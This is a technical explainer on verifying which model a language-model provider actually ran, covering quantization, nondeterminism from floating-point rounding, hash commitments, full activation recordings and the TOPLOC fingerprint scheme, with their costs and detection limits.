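# Verifying neural network computation with cryptographic proofs, fingerprints and recorded activations: how each works and what it costs

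## What has to be verified, and why it is hard

Verifiable inference is a set of methods for checking which computation produced a neural network's output. Inference means running a trained network. Most people use large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, as a remote service. A customer sends a prompt to a provider, which runs the model and sends back text. The customer pays for a particular model but cannot reliably tell from the text whether that model produced it.

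Providers have reasons to run something other than the model they advertise, and the simplest is that a smaller model costs less. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the official prices of 16 models as of 18 September 2026. A million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $10 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 from its GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A reseller who bills at the official rate for Sol but quietly forwards the requests to Luna keeps $9.50 of every $10 charged for output.

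A less visible substitution is to keep the same model but store its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, less precisely. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and quantization rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects the public measurements for mid-size open models. Four-bit weights shrink a model with 14 billion weights from about 28 GB to about 10 GB, and they made one such model, Qwen2.5-14B, 2.12 times faster on a server that handled a single request at a time. With 256 requests at once, a similar model was only 1.02 times faster, so a busy provider saves memory more than time. Few customers would notice the drop in quality, which is 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and up to about four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

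A hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places ahead of the customer's own text) saves no computation, but it can benefit the provider commercially. One test case in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) was a prompt that made the model advertise a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health. A provider can also save a little computation by replacing a long system prompt with a shorter one.

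Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, catalogues further shortcuts that are open even to a provider who holds the right weights:

- skipping some of the network's layers, or using fewer of the specialist sub-networks ("experts") in a model that has them, which saves their arithmetic;
- cutting off the older part of a long conversation, or compressing the server's memory of it, which saves space and the work of consulting it;
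- lowering the reasoning effort, which saves every hidden token that the model no longer generates;
- letting a small model draft the reply and accepting the draft unchecked, which saves most of the large model's work;
- returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request, which saves the whole computation.

A provider can apply any of these to only part of its traffic. If it recognises a test question, it can send that question to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

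There is decent evidence that customers do not always get the model they ordered. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sampled 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the replies from 11 of them had a different statistical distribution from those of Meta's released weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unofficial resellers of closed models, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These results do not establish intent, because an accidental fault can produce similar ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the software from picking the most likely tokens, which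 put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

Reading the replies more closely helps catch only large substitutions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four open models from the output of the same models in 8-bit form, using 10,000 training replies per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve. To catch changes of that size, a checker needs either numbers from inside the computation or a way to run it again.

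### From prompt to reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets a token draw on the tokens before it. It multiplies every vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, then compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it. It turns these comparisons into proportions and adds up the values in those proportions. The second part, a feed-forward block, puts each vector separately through more matrix multiplications. Each part adds its result to the vector before passing it on.

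One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers are activations, which the software stores in arrays called tensors. The vector that leaves the top of the stack is the last hidden state. Another matrix multiplication turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary (128,256 tokens for Llama 3), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The server then chooses a token, a step called sampling. It either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding or "temperature 0", or draws one at random with a generator whose starting value, the seed, determines every draw.

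Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Servers store them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them at each step.

Generation therefore has two phases. In prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which it can do because it already knows them. This takes one forward pass and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, the server generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Each needs its own forward pass, because the input to that pass is the token produced by the previous pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes one prefill pass and 499 decode passes.

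Decode is slow mainly because the graphics processor (GPU) has to fetch all the weights from memory for every token. When it handles only a few requests at once, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. In the measurements that Kadvani and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-14B produced 46.3 tokens a second at 16 bits and one request at a time. At 28 GB per token, the GPU was reading 1.3 terabytes a second. Prefill fetches each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt.

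This difference helps the verifier, the party that checks the evidence. Because the verifier already has the finished reply, it can append it to the prompt, run the whole text through the model as a single prefill, and get the activations and scores for every position at once. Providers narrow the gap by decoding many customers' replies together, so that each reading of the weights serves many replies, but Karvonen and colleagues still put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. Checking a reply this way therefore takes roughly a fifth to a third of the computing time needed to generate it, plus the time to prefill the prompt. Ong and colleagues timed a check at 81 milliseconds for Llama 2 13B.

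The shortcut works only if the verifier has the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden parts. To check the random choice of tokens, the verifier also needs the seed. As Song points out, the customer of a closed model never has all of these.

### Why honest computers disagree

Two honest computers can produce different activations from the same model and input because of rounding. This makes verification harder than rerunning the model and checking that the activations are identical.

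Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, where the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers therefore lie 1/128, or 0.0078125, apart, and the processor rounds each result to the nearest one it can store. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders:

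$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 0.0043 + 1.0 = 1.0043 \rightarrow 1.0078125$$

$$(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1.0 + 0.0027 = 1.0027 \rightarrow 1.0$$

The halfway point between the two storable neighbours is 1.00390625. Adding the two small numbers to each other first takes the total past this point, so it rounds up, whereas adding them one at a time loses both to rounding. In FP32 the two orders give the same answer here, though the order still changes the result of other sums. A single entry in a matrix product inside a language model is a sum of thousands of terms.

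*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation in results to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, adds up numbers in a different order depending on how much work it has. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums alone, but when it is small, the kernel splits every sum among several cores to keep them busy and then combines the parts. One customer's activations therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changes in order to the unpredictable timing of the GPU's many parallel threads. The essay disputes this explanation with strong evidence. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one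 GPU, gave the same answer to the last bit every time.

The digits can also vary with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the model, the software version and the implementation of attention. Ordinary attention kernels also group their sums differently in prefill and decode, so a verifier who takes the shortcut of checking by prefill can get slightly different digits even on the provider's own machine.

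Slight numerical differences can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different text. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the two leading candidates for the next token were "know" and "have". One run gave them probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, and another run of the same question gave 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, all with greedy decoding, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

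This defeats the most obvious check, which is to compare hashes. A cryptographic hash function condenses data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. A provider could send the hash of its activations, and the verifier could recompute the activations, hash them and compare. But if even one bit differs among millions of activations, the hashes will be unrelated and an honest provider will fail the check. Ong and colleagues raise this objection to VeriSplit, an earlier scheme that hashed part of the activations.

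One remedy is to remove the variation by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' replies were identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that most workloads ran 25% to 45% slower with the same feature in the serving program SGLang. Karvonen and colleagues also note that outputs are guaranteed to match only while both sides use the same software on the same kind of GPU. Providers who compete on hardware will not all agree to that.

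Another remedy is to tolerate small differences, but a cheating provider can exploit that tolerance. Quantization is a form of rounding, so the larger the differences a verifier allows to avoid accusing honest providers, the closer a slightly coarser model comes to passing. A more drastic option is to rewrite the network in integer arithmetic instead of floating point, so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The provider then has to serve the rewritten model, whose answers differ somewhat from the original's.

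### Fixing data in advance

Most of these methods use hashes to let a provider fix data now and reveal it later, although hashes cannot compare two floating-point computations. The provider first publishes a hash of the data, called a commitment. When the data is revealed, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches, so the provider cannot change the data without detection. If the hash also covers random padding (a salt), outsiders cannot work out the data by hashing their guesses.

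A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal one item out of many while keeping the others private. With eight tensors, the provider hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, those in pairs to get two, and the last two to get a single value, the root, which it publishes. To reveal the third tensor, it sends that tensor along with the hash of the fourth tensor, the hash covering the first two, and the hash covering the last four. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly, reaching only 20, or 640 bytes, for about a million items.

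Providers can commit to weights in this way as well as to activations. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the commitment to the weights is a Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the public files of an open model. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model, so the commitment shows that the provider uses the same weights each time, but not whether they belong to the advertised model. Song also puts a whole trace, the collection of activations from one computation, under a Merkle root, with a salt in every leaf.

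A provider can commit to incorrect data, but the timing of the commitment makes it useful. If the provider has to publish the root before learning which items the verifier will ask for, it cannot prepare only those items.

### What to measure

Verification methods differ in bytes stored, provider time, verifier time and what the verifier must possess. Bytes stored is the size of the evidence, usually per token. The last hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations of 2 bytes each, so storing it whole takes 8,192 bytes per token, while the short summary that Ong and colleagues propose averages 8. Provider time is the extra computing time needed to produce the evidence, whether it slows down the reply or is spent later in the background. Verifier time is the time needed to check the evidence, and it can be long even when provider time is short. A method that requires the verifier to have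 the weights suits an open model, or an auditor whom the provider trusts with a closed one, but an ordinary customer of a closed model can't use it.

Any check that tolerates rounding can raise a false alarm by rejecting an honest provider, or miss a cheat by accepting a dishonest one. Karvonen and colleagues treat verification as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the provider followed the specification and rounding explains the differences, or that it deviated. They run the specified model on trusted hardware, measure how large the honest differences get, and set the threshold accordingly. Accepting more kinds of hardware widens the range of honest differences, so larger deviations can go undetected. Even low error rates matter at scale. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier who checks a million honest replies makes 10,000 false accusations.

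Experiments measure how often a check misses cheating, but only for the cheats the experimenters tried, and a provider with a cleverer method may escape detection more often. Cryptographic proofs give a stronger guarantee. Their soundness error is the greatest probability that a false claim is accepted, whatever the provider does, as long as the mathematical assumptions hold. Solberg derives a soundness error of 2<sup>-103</sup>, about one in 10<sup>31</sup>. This figure applies only to the exact claim in the proof, so the wording of that claim matters as much as the size of the error.

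### The kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is a recording of tensors from the forward pass, which the provider saves. The verifier recomputes these tensors and checks that each number matches within a tolerance. Because the recording contains the full values rather than a summary, no information is lost, and a mismatch shows where the two computations diverged. However, the recording takes a lot of space, and the verifier needs the model's weights.

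An activation fingerprint condenses the recording to a few bytes that are robust to rounding. TOPLOC, for instance, keeps only the largest activations of the last hidden state, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The verifier still has to recompute the forward pass, so it needs the weights and most of the checking time. The fingerprint reduces the amount of evidence, and therefore the number of activations a cheating provider has to get right.

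A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a model's output without running the model. In Solberg's formulation, the provider proves that a given output follows from a given prompt, weights fixed by a public commitment, and a seed that the provider did not choose. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. Producing the proof takes the provider far more computation than generating the reply. Most of these proof systems work with whole numbers, so they require an integer model, a version of the network rewritten in exact integer arithmetic.

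A fourth approach is hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of what it ran. This requires the verifier to trust the company that made the chip.

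## Recording activation tensors in full

While generating the reply, the provider copies either the last hidden state of each token or the output of every layer off the GPU and stores it. The verifier later recomputes these tensors in a single prefill and accepts the reply if the two versions are close enough.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measure closeness by the relative L2 error. If $y$ is the recorded tensor and $\hat{y}$ the recomputed one, the check passes when

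$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert_2}{\lVert y\rVert_2} \le \tau$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. A threshold $\tau$ of 0.01 allows a total deviation of 1% of the tensor's size.

Besides the tensors, the verifier needs the exact token numbers, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. It also needs the specification that the provider claims to have followed, which for Karvonen and colleagues covers the architecture, weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for settling disputes about neural network outputs, adds the type of GPU, the kernel versions and the number formats, which affect how much an honestly computed result may vary. Every tensor also needs a label giving its request, layer and token positions, and its slice if the model is split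 across several GPUs. All this takes up little space compared with the tensors.

### The size of a recording

The size in bytes is a simple product:

$$S = q \times t \times \ell \times d \times b$$

Here $q$ is the number of queries, $t$ the tokens per query, $\ell$ the number of layers whose output the provider saves, $d$ the width of the model (the length of each token's vector) and $b$ the bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. The 70B version has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. At 2 bytes per number and 4,096 tokens per query, the formula gives:

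| Model and recording | Per token | Per query | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, last hidden state | 8,192 bytes | 33.6 MB | 3.4 TB |
| 8B, all 32 layers | 262 KB | 1.07 GB | 107 TB |
| 70B, last hidden state | 16,384 bytes | 67.1 MB | 6.7 TB |
| 70B, all 80 layers | 1.31 MB | 5.37 GB | 537 TB |

The 6.7 TB agrees with the figure Ong and colleagues give for the same workload. English text takes about 4 bytes per token, so even the last hidden state of the 70B model is about 4,000 times as large as the text it is used to verify.

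Besides its output, each layer produces queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations. The attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token, take up even more space. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each attention head (one of several in a layer) produces 4,096² weights, or 33.6 MB at two bytes each. Fast attention kernels never write these weights to memory, so a provider would have to use slower kernels to save them.

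### Copying, keeping and sending

Copying tensors off the GPU can add little time if the GPU does not have to wait. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that first copies each tensor to a reserved buffer in the GPU's own memory. The model keeps running while a separate thread moves the buffer's contents to the computer's main memory. In batch jobs with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, saving every layer's output and the final scores made the run 1.0% to 3.3% longer. Existing tools added 20% to 57%. In live serving, the new tool's overhead averaged about 6%, while a plug-in that stopped to make each copy made the wait for the first token 10 to 15 times as long.

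The connection between the GPU and main memory limits how fast activations can be recorded. Recording all layers of the 8B model sends 0.26 GB over that connection for every 1,000 tokens. Prefill handles tokens fastest, so it fills the connection first. In a test with prefill alone, Yu and colleagues found that saving a small set of tensors added 13% to 32% overhead, and saving everything, including attention proportions, added 575% to 726%. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. Their tool can also skip some requests when it falls behind, which reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one overload test. A verifier could hardly accept skipped requests, since a cheating provider could blame overload for any missing recording.

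Saving a tensor can change the model's reply. GPU software often merges successive operations and keeps the intermediate values in 32 bits, but a tool that saves those values rounds them to 16 bits. In a test by Yu and colleagues on a small model, saving layer outputs left the result bit-for-bit identical, but saving queries and keys changed it slightly.

Storing the tensors takes additional time and money. Writing them to a database on disk instead of keeping them in memory lengthened one of Yu and colleagues' test runs by a further 4.86%, and the provider must pay for the disks for as long as it has to retain the evidence. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), an interpretability study, is an example of recording without specialised tools. Its most computationally demanding step was generating text while saving hidden states, which took weeks to months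 in total and produced about 3 TB of files.

Sending the recording is harder still. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 6.7 TB in the table would take 15 hours and the 537 TB about 50 days. Karvonen and colleagues consider even one full vector per token too much data to send. A provider can avoid most of this transfer by keeping the recording and sending only a hash until someone asks for part of the recording.

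### The last layer or every layer

A verifier that recomputes the whole forward pass from the tokens can check just the last hidden state, because a skipped layer or a coarser weight matrix anywhere in the stack will change it. Ong and colleagues therefore record only that state. In their tests on Llama 2 13B, recording it in full, at 10 KB per token, gave no false alarms and missed no cheats. Their 8-byte summary did just as well in the same checking time, so keeping the full state did not improve detection of large substitutions.

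Full recordings may matter for detecting smaller changes. The summary keeps 128 of 4,096 activations at every 32nd token, so a change spread thinly over the others could go undetected. Ong and colleagues say that their method has more trouble with minor prompt edits, light fine-tuning and 8-bit arithmetic. A full recording contains more evidence of such changes, and the verifier can later apply a better statistical test to activations that the provider would otherwise have discarded.

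Recording every layer lets the verifier find where two computations diverged. For example, it can take the recorded input of layer 12, run that layer alone and compare the result with the recorded output. Yao and colleagues narrow a disagreement further, to a single operation such as one matrix multiplication. Different machines can also check different layers at the same time, and none has to hold the whole model. In *VeriLLM* (2025), several computers each run one segment of a model. A scheduler saves the hidden states at the boundaries between segments, and each verifier recomputes only its own segment.

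Jin and colleagues use the same idea to save space. They group the layers into blocks and record only the tensors at the boundaries. Because one block's output is the next one's input, $L$ layers in blocks of $B$ need $\lceil L/B\rceil+1$ tensors. The 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B need 33 tensors in blocks of one and 9 in blocks of four. The provider can then store only every fourth boundary and recompute the others when needed. With that setting, blocks of one added 14% to the response time and took 3.75 MB per request, while blocks of four added 4% and took 0.84 MB. Checking was slower with blocks of four, at 12.5 seconds against 6.3. The requests were short, since 3.75 MB holds only 458 vectors of 8,192 bytes. Each was also a single forward pass, whereas a long reply needs hundreds of decode passes.

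To check a block, the verifier needs the block's input at every position, because attention inside the block uses all the earlier tokens. If a provider records activations only at every 32nd token, as Ong and colleagues do, the verifier has to start again from the prompt.

Recording more layers also makes the last layer's output harder to fake. A provider could remove some layers, or train a smaller model, and try to reproduce the real model's final vectors. Ong and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because a small model that reliably matched those vectors would be as good as the large one. They concede that it might be possible if the large model was poorly trained. If every layer is recorded, the imitation would have to match all the intermediate vectors too.

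Even a complete recording doesn't show that the advertised model chose the tokens. A provider can let a cheaper model write the reply, run the finished text through the advertised model in one prefill and save genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this provider still has to run the correct model, and so incurs the costs it was trying to avoid. But their own estimate of how much faster prefill is than decode implies that the provider saves two thirds or more of the advertised model's decoding time, and its only added expense is running the cheaper model. The verifier therefore has to check the choice of tokens separately.

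### How much difference to allow

Even when a provider is honest, rounding can change an activation's exponent, the power of two that sets a floating-point number's scale. Ong and colleagues compared the last hidden state at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 Llama 3.1 8B replies with a recomputation, and found different exponents in 8.5% of the 8.19 million activations. Most of these exponents were off by one, but 16,071 were off by a hundred or more, because two nearly equal numbers had cancelled to exactly zero in one computation and left a tiny remainder in the other. A verifier who required every activation to match within a few per cent would therefore routinely reject honest providers. The relative L2 error avoids this problem because tiny activations contribute almost nothing to it, but for the same reason, tampering confined to those activations barely changes it.

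Jin and colleagues tested how much a dishonest provider could change without exceeding the tolerance. They searched for the smallest changes to the activations at block boundaries that would alter the model's prediction. In BF16, many of these changes were about as small as the rounding differences in honest runs, so no threshold could reject the changes and still accept the honest runs. In FP32, the rounding differences shrank by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and even the smallest harmful change was clearly distinguishable from them. Jin and colleagues conclude that inference needs at least FP32 to be verifiable in this way. This would double every figure in the table above and require providers to serve models in a format twice the size of the usual one. They also point out that the attack is hard to carry out on live traffic, because the provider would have to solve an optimisation problem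 for each reply while the customer waits.

Separate tolerances for each operation can be much tighter than one for the whole network, because rounding errors have had less chance to build up. Yao and colleagues, who also worked in FP32, compared worst-case bounds derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic with limits based on the differences they measured across four types of GPU. For transformers, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times narrower. Up to 2.4% of their attacks on the model Qwen3-8B succeeded under the worst-case bounds, but none did under the measured limits, and no honest run failed those limits. They also found that small deviations at many operations did not tend to add up to a large one.

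Measured limits on discrepancies depend on which setups the verifier counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B through a different software library, with the same weights and precision, the largest discrepancies in its choice of tokens were comparable to those from compressing the key-value cache to 8 bits. They left that library out of their honest baseline. Including it would have let a provider compress the cache with little risk of detection. They also suggest a simpler calibration, in which the verifier picks a small deviation, such as 8-bit cache compression, and tolerates anything up to its size. The customer then at least knows how large a deviation can go undetected.

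### What a recording reveals

Anyone who has the weights can turn a recording back into text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state, and reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. Its algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first recorded vector, keeps that token, and moves to the second. This requires the vectors for every position at some layer, which a full recording contains. The proof does not extend to quantized models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) covers the last layer, where the vectors also determine the text and the only difficulty is the computation needed to find it.

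A verifier who recomputes the reply already has the prompt, so the recording reveals nothing new to them. The risk is that someone else, such as a storage company or a thief, could obtain the recording and reconstruct the prompt from it. If a provider deletes a customer's conversation but keeps the activations, the conversation can still be recovered.

Recordings also make a private model easier to copy. If a recording includes both the input and the output of a weight matrix, each token supplies linear equations for the matrix's entries. In principle, 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for a matrix that takes 4,096 inputs. Layer outputs alone can still help train a copy, though they don't allow the weights to be solved for in this way. Yu and colleagues trained small models to imitate a larger one on a test of common-sense reasoning. The small models that learned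 from the larger model's hidden states and output scores did two to three percentage points better than those that learned from the output scores alone.

Jin and colleagues keep the weights private by leaving both the weights and the recording with the provider. The customer receives only hashes and later picks a block to check. An enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor on the provider's premises, recomputes the block and reports whether the check passed. This works for closed models if the customer trusts the processor's maker. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary recomputation exposes a user's data and requires a powerful GPU. They propose a commitment that lets the provider reveal only the activations the verifier requests.

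## Short fingerprints of activations

An activation fingerprint replaces the thousands of bytes per token in a full recording with a few.

The best-documented scheme is TOPLOC, from Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect. The company trains and runs models on other people's computers, so it has to check machines it doesn't control. It has released the code, with versions for the serving programs vLLM and SGLang.

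### How TOPLOC builds a fingerprint

Every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 activations of the last hidden state that are largest in magnitude. Computers that run the same model correctly are most likely to agree on these, because rounding usually changes large activations by a smaller proportion. An activation is a sum of many positive and negative terms, and its rounding error depends on the size of the terms, not the size of the total. Suppose rounding shifts every activation by 0.02. An activation of 9 becomes 9.02, which BF16 stores as 9 because neighbouring BF16 numbers near 9 are 0.0625 apart, while an activation of 0.015 more than doubles to 0.035. Large activations also contribute most to the scores for the next token, so a change to the model that affects its replies will probably change them too.

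A plain list of 128 positions and 128 values, at two bytes each, would take 512 bytes. Ong and colleagues halve this by storing a polynomial. A polynomial with 128 coefficients can pass through any 128 points with different x-coordinates. The provider uses each activation's position as x and its value as y, and stores only the coefficients. To make each value a whole number, the provider reads the 16 bits of the BF16 activation as an integer. It does all the arithmetic modulo a prime just below 65,536, which means it divides every result by the prime and keeps the remainder. This makes the calculation exact and lets each coefficient fit in two bytes.

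The positions have to fit in the same range, but some can be too large when the vectors of several tokens are joined end to end. The provider therefore looks for a modulus, a divisor that gives each of the 128 positions a different remainder. The largest candidate, 65,536, usually works.

A small example shows the whole procedure. Suppose two tokens have ten activations each, laid end to end in positions 0 to 19. The three largest are at positions 3, 8 and 14, with values 6, 3 and 8. Division by 11 leaves a remainder of 3 for both position 3 and position 14, so 11 fails as a modulus. Division by 10 leaves 3, 8 and 4, which are all different. The provider now needs a polynomial through (3, 6), (8, 3) and (4, 8), and it works modulo the prime 11. The line $6 + 2(x-3)$ passes through the points at 3 and 4. Adding $(x-3)(x-4)$ leaves those two points alone and corrects the value at 8. Multiplied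 out, this gives

$$P(x) = x^2 + 6x + 1 \pmod{11}$$

$$P(3) = 28 \equiv 6, \qquad P(8) = 113 \equiv 3, \qquad P(4) = 41 \equiv 8$$

The fingerprint consists of the modulus 10 and the coefficients 1, 6 and 1.

At full size, a fingerprint consists of 128 two-byte coefficients and a two-byte modulus, so it takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing those tokens' last hidden states in full would take 262,144 bytes for Llama 3.1 8B, 1,016 times as much. Nearly all of this saving comes from discarding activations, and the polynomial only halves what remains. The fingerprint stays the same size for wider models, so the saving is about 2,000-fold for the 70B version, whose vectors are twice as long.

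### How the verifier checks it

The verifier runs the prompt and reply through the model in one prefill, finds the 128 largest activations, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. If the provider ran the same computation, the polynomial's values nearly match the verifier's activations.

The two sides may choose slightly different sets of 128 positions, because the activations ranked around 128th are close in size and rounding can change which ones make the list. In the small example, suppose the verifier's list contains position 6 instead of 14. The polynomial gives $P(6) = 73 \equiv 7$, which is unrelated to the activation at position 6. At full size, an unrelated number has the right exponent about once in 256 times, so a mismatched position nearly always produces a mismatched exponent.

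For BF16, a fingerprint fails the check in any of these cases:

- more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ;
- among the activations whose exponents agree, the mantissas (the digits after the leading one) differ by more than 10 steps on average;
- the median mantissa difference is more than 8 steps.

A BF16 mantissa has 128 possible values. Two unrelated mantissas differ by about 43 steps on average, with a median of about 37, so the thresholds easily rule out chance agreement. But they are a loose test of precision, because ten steps are 4% to 8% of an activation's value, and the check can still pass when 30% of the exponents disagree completely.

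FP32 needs different thresholds because one BF16 step spans 65,536 FP32 steps. Ong and colleagues allow 8 mismatched exponents, a mean difference of 256 steps and a median of 128. A provider who promises FP32 but computes in BF16 should easily exceed these limits, since a single rounding to BF16 moves a number by about 16,000 FP32 steps on average.

### The experiments

Ong and colleagues tested the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. In the honest runs, the provider and verifier used different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and attention kernels. In the dishonest runs, the provider used another model, computed in BF16 instead of FP32, or added a hidden system prompt. The hidden prompts were the vitamin advertisement, an instruction to praise tacos and an instruction to avoid opinions on homelessness or poverty. The researchers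 report both typical and worst errors for each condition, which is useful because a threshold has to allow for the worst honest fingerprint.

The check accepted every honest run and caught every dishonest one, but its error rate in use could still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so an experiment with no errors rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/n$. If 2,000 honest replies all pass, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million honest replies. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million honest replies with no false alarms. Fingerprints from the same reply share a prompt, a model and a machine, so they are not independent, and counting each one as a separate test would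 exaggerate the evidence.

The calculation also assumes that future replies resemble the ones tested. This is plausible for honest providers if they use similar hardware and receive similar prompts. But dishonest providers can choose their method after reading the thresholds, so a perfect score in the taco and vitamin tests is weak evidence of how often the check will miss a cheat designed to pass it.

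Creating the fingerprints takes the provider little time. Ong and colleagues report 0.26 milliseconds to commit and 81 milliseconds to validate. Baser and colleagues, who compare TOPLOC with their own scheme, report 141 milliseconds for TOPLOC on a 512-token reply from Llama 2 13B, which is 0.28 milliseconds per token, or 1.4% of the 10.2 seconds needed to generate the reply. Verification is more demanding, since the verifier needs the weights and, in the same comparison, 71 GB of GPU memory.

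A check takes 81 milliseconds, while generating one reply alone takes 10.2 seconds, so checking is about 125 times as fast. It is only three to five times as fast as generation by a busy provider.

### Deviations that fit inside the tolerance

Ong and colleagues list several changes that TOPLOC may miss, of which 8-bit arithmetic probably has the most commercial appeal. The more precise of the two common FP8 formats keeps three binary digits after the leading one, so one FP8 step equals 16 BF16 steps. Rounding a number to FP8 once moves it by about 4 BF16 steps on average, well within the permitted 10. This calculation can't predict the result of real FP8 inference, which rounds the inputs to many multiplications rather than the final vector, with errors that partly cancel and partly accumulate. But it shows why a threshold wide enough for honest BF16 runs might also accept FP8.

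Karvonen and colleagues judge that TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for all models, fail to detect small deviations such as quantization. They kept the fingerprints, fitted new thresholds to each model, and varied how many bytes the provider sent. They tried to detect an 8-bit key-value cache, which is a subtler change than 8-bit weights. They scored detection by AUC (1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing) while holding false alarms below 1%. The table shows how many bytes per token TOPLOC needed for each score.

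| AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54 |

When both sides used the same type of GPU, less than a tenth of TOPLOC's usual 8 bytes per token was enough to detect 8-bit compression. When an A100 produced the fingerprints and an H200 checked them, 8 bytes per token gave an AUC of a little over 0.95. A verifier can therefore detect the compression with very few bytes only if it has calibrated its thresholds and its hardware is similar to the hardware that produced the fingerprints.

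Light fine-tuning is hard to detect for the same reason. A provider might train the advertised model a little further, for example to recommend a product, and serve the result. If the weights change only slightly, most activations may move by less than the tolerance, even though the few replies that matter have changed. Minor edits to the prompt can be hard to detect for a similar reason, and the verifier may not have the right prompt to compare against.

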